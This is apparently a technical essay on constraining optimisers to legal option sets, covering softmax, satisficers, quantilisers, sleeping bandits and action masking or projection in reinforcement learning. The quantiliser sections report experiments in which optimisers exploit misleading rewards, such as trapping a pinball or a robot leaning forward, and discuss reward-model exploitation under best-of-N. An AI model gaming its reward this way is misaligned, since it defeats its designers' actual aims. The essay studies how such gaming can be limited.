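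Because the original losses are convex, ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(w*) is at most ⟨g_t, w_t − w*⟩, so a bound on the linear losses also bounds the regret. The distance S is convex because L is, so the altered losses are convex too, as A's guarantee requires. If the legal rents were instead 1,000 to 1,400 and 1,800 to 2,000, the distance from the legal set would grow as the rent rose from 1,400 to 1,600, then shrink as it rose to 1,800. This distance isn't convex, and its slope might keep pushing the learner back to the lower range when the best rent was in the upper one.

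For Euclidean distance, a refinement removes the factor of 2 by penalising distance from L only when moving further away would reduce the loss. Let n_t be the unit vector pointing from w_t to z_t, and let c_t = max(0, −⟨g_t, n_t⟩). The altered loss becomes ⟨g_t, x⟩ + c_t S(x), with no penalty when z_t is already legal. This loss is still at least ⟨g_t, w_t⟩ at z_t and equals ⟨g_t, w*⟩ at w*, so the same argument gives a regret of at most R_A(w*). The slope that A receives is either g_t or g_t without its component along n_t, so it is no steeper than before.

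Cutkosky and Orabona call their method a black-box reduction because they assume nothing about how A works internally. But they do assume that A has a regret guarantee, which a satisficer or a constant optimiser generally lacks. Their theorem limits how much worse the constrained learner can do than the best fixed legal point. It doesn't ensure that the learner makes the choices A would have made if it had been built for L, which is the property domain restriction is meant to preserve.

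## Classes of optimisers built for changing option sets

A designer who is free to choose the optimiser can avoid working out how to restrict it by starting with an optimiser family, which already includes a rule for the legal set L. The choice of family matters because some families change their behaviour much more than others when options disappear.

### Softmax and Luce's axiom

A softmax rule draws an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the payoffs:

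P_S(x) = e^{u(x)/τ} / Σ_{y∈S} e^{u(y)/τ}.

The temperature τ > 0 controls how selective the rule is. Near zero, the rule almost always picks the best option, and at high temperatures it picks almost uniformly.

Suppose we run softmax on all of X, set the probabilities of illegal options to zero and divide the rest by their total, P_X(L). If Z is the sum of the exponentials over X, a legal option x then has probability

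P_X(x) / P_X(L) = (e^{u(x)/τ} / Z) / (Σ_{y∈L} e^{u(y)/τ} / Z)
= e^{u(x)/τ} / Σ_{y∈L} e^{u(y)/τ} = P_L(x).

So this procedure gives the same result as running softmax on L. For example, suppose Alice scores 5, Bob 4 and Charlie, who is ineligible, 6, with τ = 1. Softmax over all three picks Alice with probability 0.24, Bob with 0.09 and Charlie with 0.67. Without Charlie, the probabilities are 0.73 for Alice and 0.27 for Bob, and they would be the same if Charlie had scored 0.

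The property behind this is Luce's rule, also known as Luce's choice axiom. If S is part of T and x is in S, then

P_T(x) = P_T(S) × P_S(x).

Under the axiom, the chance of choosing x from the larger menu equals the chance of choosing something in S times the chance of choosing x when only S is on offer. If every option has a positive probability, the axiom also implies that each option has a fixed weight and the rule chooses in proportion to the weights. We can take P_X(x) as the weight of x. Any such rule is a softmax at temperature 1 whose payoffs are the logarithms of the weights, so softmax is essentially the only random rule for which renormalising is right for every legal set.

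Renormalising is also better than drawing repeatedly until a legal option comes up, although both give the same probabilities. If Charlie scored 20, repeated drawing would take about 2.4 million draws on average to get an eligible student.

The guarantee fails if illegal options affect the weights. Some programs standardise their scores before applying softmax: they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean makes no difference, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the temperature, so an illegal option with an extreme score makes the choice among legal options more random. To prevent this, the program has to standardise over only the legal set L.

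Luce's axiom can also be the wrong requirement. Suppose an agent is equally likely to send an email or wait. If someone adds a second draft of the email that differs only by a comma, softmax gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the agent sends an email two times out of three. The number of poor options matters too. If one option is worth 10 and 99,999 others are worth 0, softmax at τ = 1 picks the best one only 18% of the time. If a rule removes all but 99 of the poor options, softmax picks the best one 99.6% of the time. The rule keeps the odds between any two remaining options the same, but it removes nearly all the randomness, which is a problem for a designer who wanted some.

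### Averages and aspirations

The family for the better-than-average optimiser takes the mean payoff over whatever options are available. On a finite legal set, it always returns at least one option, because the highest payoff can't be below the mean.

If an optimiser accepts any legal option whose payoff is at least the mean across all legal options, its threshold changes when the law does. Suppose a program can charge any rent from 1,000 to 2,000 euros in steps of 100, and the payoff is the rent. The mean is 1,500, so the program accepts rents of 1,500 or more. If a cap makes rents above 1,600 illegal, the mean falls to 1,300 and the program starts to accept 1,300 and 1,400. If the law instead sets a minimum rent of 1,400, the mean rises to 1,700 and the program rejects 1,500 and 1,600, although both are still legal.

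The rule requires these changes, so they are a reason to choose the family carefully. They also let a program that writes its own list of options lower its standard. It can make a mediocre plan better than average by adding ten legal but useless plans. The designer can prevent this by keeping the list fixed, or by giving the options weights that don't depend on how many the program proposes.

A satisficer needs a standard that it can still meet after the options change. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops agents that aim for an interval of expected totals. When the interval doesn't fit within what an action can still achieve, the agent shifts it up or down until it fits, and shrinks it if necessary. In the rent example, a program that aims for 1,700 to 1,900 would aim for 1,400 to 1,600 after the cap of 1,600. A satisficer would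 become a maximiser if its anchor moved to the cap, but the interval prevents this unless the legal range is very narrow.

### Quantilisers under a constraint

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers because a payoff function may leave out something its designer cares about. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser's base distribution μ might reflect how likely a human is to take each action.

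In the definition that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses, every option above a cut-off has probability μ(x)/q. The option at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and options below it get none. No option is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it is under μ. If c(x) ≥ 0 is a cost that the payoffs leave out, and Q(x) is the probability that the quantiliser picks x, then

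Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ μ(x)c(x).

A quantiliser that draws from the best fraction q of the base distribution has an expected cost at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If it draws from the best tenth, its expected cost is at most ten times as high, even if nobody knows what the cost is. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same limit on each option's probability has a higher expected payoff. The highest payoff under that limit comes from giving the best options as much probability as the limit allows until no probability is left, as a quantiliser does.

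Now suppose that four equally likely options are worth 10, 8, 6 and 4, the option worth 10 is illegal, and q = 1/2. The quantiliser draws the options worth 10 and 8 with equal probability. If we discard the illegal one, it always picks the option worth 8. In the legal base, which is μ conditioned on L, each legal option has probability 1/3. Filtering has therefore tripled the probability of the option worth 8 relative to the legal base, although a quantiliser with q = 1/2 should at most double it.

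If we condition the base on L first, 8 and 6 each have probability 1/3. The best half of the conditioned base contains all of 8's probability and half of 6's, so the quantiliser picks 8 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3, which respects the limit.

| Method | Probability of 8 | Probability of 6 | Largest multiple of the legal base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Forbidden payoff of −∞ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
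| Replacing 10 with 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Replacing 10 with 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Conditioning the base on L | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

If the option worth 8 does 30 units of hidden damage and the others do none, the expected damage is 10 for the legal base, 20 for the conditioned quantiliser, which is exactly the limit, and 30 for the filtered one. The forbidden payoff keeps the expected damage down to 15 but lowers the expected payoff from 7.33 to 7.

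In general, filtering produces a quantiliser on the legal base with a different fraction,

q′ = q × Q(L) / μ(L),

where Q(L) and μ(L) are the probabilities of a legal option under the quantiliser and under the base. Filtering makes a mild optimiser less mild whenever the quantiliser picks illegal options more often than the base does. In the example, q′ is 1/3. If the option worth 4 were the illegal one, q′ would be 2/3 and the filtered quantiliser would be too lenient. But people often prohibit options because they are tempting, so the first case is probably more common.

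Suppose a team has 1,000 human demonstrations of a task and trains a program to imitate the best 100. The team then discovers that 200 of the demonstrations break a rule, including 80 of the best 100. If it deletes only those 80 and trains on the other 20, the program imitates the best 2.5% of the 800 legal demonstrations, and the limit on cost rises from 10 to 40 times the legal base. The team should instead delete all 200 first, then take the best 80 of the remaining 800.

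Conditioning preserves the limit only relative to the legal base. Relative to the original base, the limit becomes 1/(q × μ(L)), because conditioning makes every legal option 1/μ(L) times as likely. If only 1% of ordinary behaviour is legal (μ(L) = 0.01), a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could do 1,000 times as much harm as ordinary behaviour.

Conditioning also assumes that the people whose choices make up the base distribution would follow Luce's axiom. Suppose a company's staff place 60% of their orders with supplier A, 30% with B and 10% with C, and a new rule excludes A. Conditioning gives B 75% and C 25%. But if the staff used A and C for urgent orders and B for everything else, they would send A's orders to C, raising its share to 70%. The conditioned base would no longer represent what trusted people do, and the designer would need new demonstrations from staff working under the rule.

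A default action can remove the guarantee on a strategy's performance. Carey's version of Taylor's theorem implies that a strategy has no lower limit on its performance if it ever picks an action that never occurs under the base distribution. If that distribution comes from demonstrations that never include doing nothing, the guarantee doesn't cover a program that does nothing whenever its first choice is illegal.

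### Later work on quantilisers

Carey asks when quantilising is better than optimising or imitating. He divides true performance into the stated payoff and an implicit reward, which the program doesn't know. If the implicit reward can be very bad but has an upper limit, quantilisers offer the best guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or plain optimisation offers a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation offers any guarantee.

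When the implicit reward is never positive and averages −k over the demonstrations, a quantiliser's expected performance is at least its expected stated payoff minus k/q. Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 therefore improves this lower bound only if it raises the expected stated payoff by more than 9k. A forum post, *When to use quantilization*, adds that maximising a weighted sum of optimisation and imitation objectives isn't a safe substitute, because it tends to settle on a single action, whose implicit reward might be hugely negative.

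Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated environments with misleading rewards. A car between two hills was rewarded for moving right, although the real aim was to finish quickly. A walking robot was rewarded for leaning forward. A pinball program could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The optimisers exploited all three rewards and performed badly on the real aims, and the quantilisers did better. Compared with imitation, however, quantilising did substantially better only on the robot task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. The theory's guarantee covered only the pinball task, so the theory was a poor predictor of where quantilising would help.

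*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilisation to an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Its average loss is guaranteed to be close to zero when only a small fraction of states are corrupt. Filtering works on this agent as it does on a satisficer with a fixed threshold, but it can still weaken the guarantee by raising that fraction. If 5 of 100 states are corrupt and a rule prohibits 50 sound ones, the corrupt fraction doubles to 10%.

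MIRI notes that repeated decisions are a problem for ordinary quantilisers. If a program quantilises separately at each of ten steps with q = 1/2, a particular sequence of actions can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead quantilises over whole policies, assuming the reward includes an unknown penalty, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The policy can still choose each action from the current state and time alone.

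Best-of-N is a simpler approximation of a quantilizer. It draws N options from the base distribution and takes the best. A comment in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* describes it as almost as good. Each option has only N chances to be drawn, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times its probability under the base distribution. If the program discards illegal draws before it picks the best, the same limit holds relative to the base distribution restricted to legal options.

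Checking only the winner, and starting again if it is illegal, can break the limit. Suppose that of 100 equally likely options, the best is legal, the next 50 are illegal and the other 49 are legal. With N = 2, this procedure picks the best option nearly four times as often as the legal base does, because the illegal options outrank the 49 poor legal ones and cause a new draw, but never outrank the best option.

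Best-of-N, which is common in language models, samples several responses and selects the one that a learned reward model scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that this can select bad responses when the reward model is accurate only for typical ones, and proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of atypical responses. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian et al. (2026) study a smoothed version that favours the highest-scoring sample less strongly. They bound how far it moves from the base distribution and find that smoothing helps most when the reward scores are poor.

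Designers may not accept the loss of performance from using a quantiliser, which is less selective on every task, including the many where the best option is harmless. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilisers restrict planning and execution uniformly, and that they are unlikely to improve safety enough to justify the lost performance.

### Learning when some options are asleep

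The optimisers described so far take the payoffs as given, but a learner has to discover them while the set of available options changes. In the sleeping experts problem, the learner picks one available option in each round and then sees how the options performed. In the related sleeping bandits problem, it sees only the payoff of the option it picked. Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma studied both problems.

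The usual measure of regret compares the learner with the best single option, but that option may often be unavailable. Suppose A pays 3 and is available in every other round, while B always pays 2 and is always available. Over 100 rounds, A can earn at most 150 and B earns 200. The ranking "A if available, otherwise B" earns 250. As Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, explain, researchers therefore often use the best ranking as the benchmark. If σ(L_t) is the highest-ranked option available in round t, v_t gives the payoffs and x_t is the learner's choice, the regret is

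R_T = max over rankings σ of Σ (v_t(σ(L_t)) − v_t(x_t)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

This benchmark suits maximisers, which always follow some ranking. A program designed to choose average options would have large regret even if it worked exactly as intended.

### Action sets that vary with the state

In reinforcement learning, an action can affect which actions are available later. The standard model, as in Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes, gives each state its own set of actions. This is enough for chess, where the position determines the legal moves.

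*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines all the action sets into one. The agent can try any action at any time, and the environment uses a replacement map to turn an invalid action into a valid one or into no action.

In Boutilier and colleagues' model, the available actions can differ between two visits to the same state. For instance, an advertising program may face the same query twice, with one campaign running out of money in between. The set of available actions is random, and its distribution depends only on the current state.

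The designer could include the available set in the description of the state, but with m actions this can multiply the number of states by 2ᵐ, which is about a million for 20 actions. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a maximiser doesn't need the extra states. Its best policy ranks the actions in each original state and takes the highest-ranked one available.

The proof uses the value of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. That value doesn't depend on which other actions were available. If j is worth more than k when both are available, it is still worth more when a third action is removed. So an optimal policy can't strictly prefer j to k on one menu and k to j on another.

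The ranking still has to account for restrictions in later states. In one of their examples, an agent in state 1 can stay there or go to state 2, and either choice gives a reward of 1/2. In state 2, the action Up gives a reward of 1 but is available only with probability p, while Down gives 0 and is always available. Both lead back to state 1. An agent that calculates values as if Up were always available keeps going to state 2 and gets an average reward of (1/2 + p)/2 per step. If p is 0.2, the average is 0.35, compared with 0.5 for staying in state 1. The agent never takes an unavailable action, but it loses 30% of the reward because it ignored the restriction when planning.

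Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state, needs only a small change to handle changing option sets. When the program updates the value of its last action, it adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, instead of the best of all actions. If each state and action has a separate entry, the values converge to the correct ones under the usual conditions. The method doesn't require the availability probabilities.

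Large problems need a neural network or another approximation instead of a table, and then the guarantee no longer holds. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right, and two actions with the same names. Every reward is 0, so the correct values are all 0. The approximation uses one weight for each action and makes each action's value in the right state twice its value in the left state. The weights start at −2 for left and −5 for right.

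Suppose the program learns repeatedly from a single move to the right state, where the left action is unavailable. The only value it can use for the next state is twice the weight for right. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the weight goes from −5 to −5.5, then −6.05, and continues towards −∞. If the program ignored the restriction, it would use the left action's value of −4, and the weight would settle at −4, which is also wrong but does not diverge.

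Chandak and colleagues propose adjusting the policy directly. The policy π(s, S, x) gives the probability of action x in state s when the set S is available, and its adjustable parameters define a family of optimisers. A policy-gradient method changes these parameters in the direction that raises the expected total reward, averaged over the action sets that occur. If the policy is smooth enough and the learning rate falls at a suitable speed, the gradient goes to zero with probability 1. Softmax over the available actions can meet these conditions, a practical advantage over rules with a sharp cut-off, such as better-than-average.

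Both papers assume that the program's past behaviour doesn't affect which actions are available, except through the current state. This is reasonable for roadworks but less so for laws. If a program raises rents until the city introduces a cap, it has changed its own set of legal actions. The designer would have to include the political situation in the state, or the program would never learn that high rents can lead to a cap.

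### The constructions compared

The table shows the result of each construction on each test case when L is finite and non-empty. The designer has to choose the restriction in the last column, and a result is right if it matches that restriction.

| Optimiser | Filtering | Forbidden payoff | Replacement map | Restriction to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | Right or empty | Right with −∞ | Right | Best legal options |
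| Argmin | Right or empty | Right with +∞ | Right | Worst legal options |
| Satisficer, legal anchor | Right | Right with −∞ | Right | Same anchor |
| Satisficer, illegal anchor | Illegal anchor still sets the standard | Accepts everything with −∞ | Substitute becomes the anchor | Needs a new anchor |
| Better-than-average | Can be wrong or empty | Accepts everything with −∞ | Depends on the substitutes | Mean over L |
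| Constant (set S) | Right | No effect | Adds substitutes for illegal members of S | Legal members of S |
| Quantiliser | Can be too selective, too lenient or empty | Too lenient with −∞, sometimes illegal | Depends on the substitutes | Base conditioned on L |
| Softmax | Right after renormalising | Right with −∞ | Depends on the substitutes | Softmax over L |

One objection to optimiser families is that they require the designer to specify how the optimiser chooses, which gives up the aim of constraining an optimiser without knowing this. A family is also little help with a program that wasn't designed this way, such as a trained neural network, which doesn't come with a rule for every option set.

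An optimiser's choices on X don't determine its restriction to L, so the missing information has to come from further assumptions. Forbidden payoffs and replacement maps depend on assumptions too. With a family of optimisers, the designer states the assumptions openly, so other people can check them before the program runs.

The reply is convincing for anyone building a new optimiser, but the objection still holds for programs that already exist. A designer can sometimes use a trained network only to score the options, and a rule from a known family to choose among the legal ones. The family then guarantees how the final choice responds to the legal set, whatever network produced the scores, but it can't correct the scores. If the network was trained with every action available, it may still score state 2 highly because of an action that is rarely available.

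## Masks and projections in reinforcement learning

A neural network in training learns from the actions it takes, so a constraint on those actions also changes what it learns. Masks, penalties and replacement maps can produce different policies even when they enforce the same set of legal actions. Timing also matters, because a designer may want to remove a constraint after training or add one only then.

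### Learning with a mask

A policy network gives each action x in state s a score z_x(s), called a logit. Let m_x(s) be 1 if x is legal in s and 0 if it isn't. The masked policy is softmax over the legal actions:

π′(x | s) = m_x(s) e^{z_x(s)} / Σ_y m_y(s) e^{z_y(s)}.

In practice, programmers usually replace the illegal logits with a very low number, such as −10⁸.

Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that policy-gradient training still works with a mask, even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The gradient computed through the mask is therefore the correct gradient for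 the masked policy.

In one example, a program chooses among four actions with equal logits, one of them illegal. It takes the first action, which is legal, and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update raises the first action's logit by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25, in units of the learning rate. With the mask, the first logit rises by 0.67, the other two legal ones each fall by 0.33, and the illegal one does not change. Besides rescaling the probabilities, the mask therefore stops the illegal action's logit from receiving any direct training in that state.

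Huang and Ontañón tested masks in a simple strategy game where the program earns points by harvesting resources and returning them to base. At each step, the program first selects a unit to command. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can use, so the share of choices that are legal shrinks as the map grows. The table shows the average score with a mask and with the best of four penalty settings, which ranged from 0 to 1 per illegal choice.

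| Map | Chance that a random choice of unit is legal | Best penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the 10 × 10 map, the program learned to stop selecting illegal units under every penalty above zero, but it still scored almost nothing. With the mask, it did not have to learn to avoid illegal units, and it solved even the largest map within 18% of its training steps. The mask covered only the choice of unit and target, so the program could still get other details of a command wrong.

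The mask has to apply to the gradient update as well as to the choice of action. Huang and Ontañón also tried using the mask to choose actions but not to compute the gradient. This usually worked, but on the largest map the program needed 49% of its training steps to solve the task.

### The maximum in Q-learning

Q-learning has no policy gradient, but it needs the mask in its updates as well as in its choice of actions. The maximum in each update must cover only the actions that are legal in the next state, as it must when action sets vary between visits to a state.

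Masking illegal actions when the program chooses an action, but not when it takes the maximum over next-state values in the Q-learning update, can cause a permanent error. Suppose an illegal action in the next state s′ starts with an estimated value of 10, the best legal action there is worth 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The unmasked maximum makes reaching s′ look worth 9 instead of 1.8, so the program keeps going there. Without any mask, it would eventually try the illegal action and correct the estimate, but the mask on its choices prevents this, so a table of values would keep the 10 forever.

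### Suppressing actions that are legal elsewhere

Training without a mask can also make a program less likely to choose an action in states where it is legal. Suppose a program explores a dungeon and must use a "descend" action to go down a staircase. Until it reaches the staircase, descending is useless everywhere, so training makes the action less likely. If the network handles corridors and staircases similarly, the program also becomes less likely to descend at the staircase. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this valid action suppression.

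Their analysis describes a state by a vector of features φ(s), which corresponds to the last layer of a neural network before its outputs. Each action a has a weight vector w_a, and its logit is the inner product of φ(s) and w_a. On average, training changes the logit of an action in proportion to

π(a | s) × A(s, a),

where the advantage A(s, a) is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. A bad action has a negative advantage, so its logit falls. The program lowers the logit by changing w_a, and the same w_a determines the action's logit everywhere else.

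Let s* be a state that the program hasn't visited yet, where a is legal. The theorem says that, after training has lowered the logit of a at s* by a total of K,

π(a | s*) ≤ e^{−K}/n,

where n is the number of actions. With 43 actions, each starts with a probability of 0.023. If K is 5, the probability of descending at the staircase is at most 0.00016, or about one attempt in 6,400.

The theorem assumes fixed features and equal starting probabilities, and it has two further conditions:

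- In every state visited so far, a is illegal and worse than the best legal action by some margin.
- The features of s* have a positive inner product with the average features of the visited states. The average gives more weight to states where a is likelier and its disadvantage is larger.

The second condition ensures that lowering the logit in the visited states also lowers it at s*. The rest of the proof is short.

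1. The advantages in a state, weighted by the action probabilities, add up to zero. The changes to the n logits therefore also add up to zero, both in the visited states and at s*.
2. Take the starting logits to be 0, so that their exponentials add up to n. Because the exponential function is convex and the average logit stays at 0, the sum never falls below n.
3. The probability of a at s* is e^{−K} divided by that sum, so it is at most e^{−K}/n.

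The bound is exponential in K, although the paper describes it as exponential in the number of training steps. Each step adds to K in proportion to the current probability of action a in the visited states, so K grows more slowly as a becomes less likely there.

Many programs add a small bonus, weighted by β, for keeping their choices random. Zabounidis and colleagues show that this bonus guarantees an action a minimum probability of exp(−r_max/(β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. This minimum can be tiny. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, it is e^{−10,000}.

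The experiments found suppression of a legal action in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Typically only five to eight are legal at a time, and illegal ones do nothing. Without a mask, the probability of choosing to descend where it was legal fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

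The final scores differed much less. After a billion frames, the largest of the three networks scored 45.6 with masks and 43.9 without. On a simpler version of the game, the same network scored 18.9 with masks and 19.2 without. Suppression mostly delayed learning in these tests, because the programs eventually reached enough staircases to learn the action again. Suppression would matter more if training ended before that happened.

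### Removing the mask after training

A program may have perfect information about which actions are legal in a simulator and none in the real world, so its designer may have to train it with a mask and deploy it without one. In Huang and Ontañón's game, removing the mask after training cut the score from 40 to about 17 on the two largest maps. On those maps, the program selected an illegal unit about 150 times per game, and each game lasted at most 200 steps.

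Results were worse in Craftax, where the scores of programs trained with masks fell to −0.9 without them, whichever network the programs used. The game subtracts 0.1 for each lost point of health, so a program would get this score by losing nine points of health and achieving nothing.

The mask explains much of this. An illegal action's logit gets no direct training in states where the action is illegal, so the network isn't trained to keep it low. Zabounidis and colleagues also measured the correlation between the network's features in states where a given action was legal and in states where it was illegal. With masks, the correlation stayed at roughly 0.8 or above, because the network didn't need to distinguish the two kinds of state. Without masks, it fell to about 0.3 for descending, which they treat as a side effect of suppression.

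The proposed remedy is to keep the mask during training and also train the network to predict which actions are legal. The prediction shares the network's features with the policy, so the features have to reflect legality. Training gives more weight to mistakes that would change the policy most, so wrongly ruling out an action the program is about to take counts more than misjudging one it would never choose. This method lowered the correlation to about 0.4. The designer can also use the predictions as a mask when the true one is unavailable.

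On Craftax, the largest network trained this way scored 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 with predicted ones. The paper reports a 2% loss from removing the true masks, which it calculates by comparing 43.2 with the 43.9 scored by a network trained without masks. Compared with 48.8, the loss is about 11%. Predicted masks therefore avoid the collapse, but for this network, training without masks would have worked about as well. On the other two networks, predicted masks scored 28.6 and 36.4, compared with 26.9 and 36.7 for training without masks.

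The predictions were about 99% accurate. If that figure counts each action separately, a program with 43 actions still gets about one wrong prediction every two or three steps. The method also needs correct legality labels throughout training, so it does not remove the need for a legality test.

### Replacing, projecting and masking continuous actions

Continuous actions need a different kind of mask. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared replacement and projection with a mask that rescales the program's whole range of actions to fit inside the legal set.

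Their mask works on boxes. In one dimension, if the full range is from a to b and the legal range is from a′ to b′, the program's action x becomes

(x − a)(b′ − a′)/(b − a) + a′.

For example, if the full range is −1.5 to 1.5 and the legal range is −0.3 to 0.3, an action of 1 becomes 0.2. Legal actions change too, so 0.2 becomes 0.04. This is a decoder rather than a replacement map, and it requires the two boxes to have the same centre. If the legal set has another shape, the designer has to fit a box inside it and give up the legal actions outside the box.

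The three methods also lead a program to explore differently. Suppose it proposes actions evenly between −1 and 1, but only those between −0.5 and 0.5 are legal. Projection sends a quarter of the proposals to each edge, so the program tries −0.5 and 0.5 far more often than any action in between. Random replacement and masking both spread the executed actions evenly over the legal range.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. Before training, they computed a set of safe states from which some action always keeps the system inside the set, as long as disturbances stay within known limits. An action was legal if every state it could lead to was in this set. They used five training algorithms, with ten runs of each.

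None of the constrained programs broke the rules, while the unconstrained ones still did after their training had settled. On the drone, random replacement earned the highest average reward of the three methods and intervened less often than projection. Penalising the program whenever it proposed an illegal action improved both replacement and projection, and both then earned more than the average unconstrained program. The continuous mask worked well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the drone.

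When the system corrects a proposed action, the designer also has to decide whether the learner records the proposal or the executed action. Recording the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement. Some algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy, and a random substitute may be one that the policy would almost never choose.

Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless a designer already had the necessary equations. Projection was harder to implement and intervened more often, and small numerical errors could leave the search for the nearest legal action without a solution. Their tests covered only two stabilisation tasks. Later work found a more specific reason for projection's difficulties.

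### Projection in the environment or in the policy

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare two places to put the projection. Let Φ(s, x) be the legal action nearest to x in state s.

In the first design, Φ is part of the environment. The learner proposes x, the environment executes Φ(s, x), and the learner receives only the resulting reward and next state. The training algorithm doesn't need to change. In the second, Φ is the last layer of the policy, so the policy produces only legal actions and training computes gradients through the projection.

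Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best possible performance if every state the program can reach has a convex, non-empty set of legal actions, so that the nearest legal action always exists and is unique.

1. Take any policy in the first design. Projecting its proposals gives a legal policy for the second design that executes the same actions with the same probabilities, so it earns the same expected reward.
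2. Every legal action is the projection of something, if only of itself. So for any legal policy in the second design, some policy in the first design executes the same actions.
3. Neither design can therefore outperform the other at its best.

The argument holds for any replacement map, whether or not it uses distance, because every replacement map leaves legal actions unchanged and so can output all of them. The two designs have the same optimal performance, but they may not learn equally well.

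The choice of design makes no difference for algorithms such as A2C, which choose actions at random and estimate only the value of states, not of individual actions. If both designs start with the same parameters, they make identical updates throughout training. The designs differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy network gives a single action in each state. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each action, and training moves the policy's action in the direction that raises this estimate.

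### When many illegal actions become one legal action

When projection replaces a range of illegal actions with the same legal one, the payoff is flat across that range, as with rents above the cap. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. For example, if an action is a pair of numbers that must both lie between −1 and 1, projection changes both (0.5, 3) and (0.5, 7) to (0.5, 1).

When the environment does the projection, an accurate critic gives (0.5, 3) and (0.5, 7) the same value, so it gives the policy no gradient in that direction.

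With projection in the policy, the critic considers only legal actions, but training multiplies its gradient by the derivative of the projection. At (0.5, 3), a small change to the first number carries through to the executed action and a small change to the second doesn't, so the derivative is the matrix

[1 0; 0 0].

This matrix has rank 1 instead of 2, so it removes one of the two directions in which the policy could improve. At a corner, the policy loses both directions. For example, the proposals near (3, 4) all become (1, 1), so the derivative is zero and the policy receives no gradient from that state.

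Real critics are only approximations, and their errors can make the first design work better because they may leave some slope where the true values are flat. In the second design, the projection itself causes the loss, so it occurs regardless of the critic's accuracy.

A one-to-one mask, such as Krasowski and colleagues' rescaling of boxes, avoids aliasing because different proposals always lead to different legal actions. Stolz and colleagues (2024) developed continuous masks further in *Excluding the Irrelevant*. Markgraf and colleagues place this work among methods that sample from inside the legal set instead of correcting actions afterwards. Such methods often need the set to have a shape whose centre or boundary can be computed quickly, whereas projection can work directly from the constraints.

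### Penalties that restore the gradient

The usual repair for projection in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

w‖x − Φ(s, x)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action, multiplied by a weight w. If w is 1, proposing (0.5, 3) costs 4 and proposing (0.5, 2) costs 1. The values are no longer flat, so the policy can move back towards the legal set. A program that proposes only legal actions pays nothing, which means that the penalty doesn't lower the best possible reward. Cutkosky and Orabona's reduction for online learning adds a distance penalty for the same reason.

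When projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't restore the lost gradient direction, because the gradient still passes through the projection. Earlier researchers instead added the squared distance directly to the policy's training objective. This pulls an illegal proposal towards the edge of the legal set but no further, and it accounts for only the current step. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties that follow from a proposal. This critic's gradient reaches the policy without passing through the projection, and the policy can move its proposals into the interior of the legal set.

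They tested these methods on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average return for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each method with a penalty, it shows the best result from four values of w.

| Task | In the environment | In the environment, with penalty | In the policy | In the policy, with distance term | In the policy, with penalty critic |
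|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

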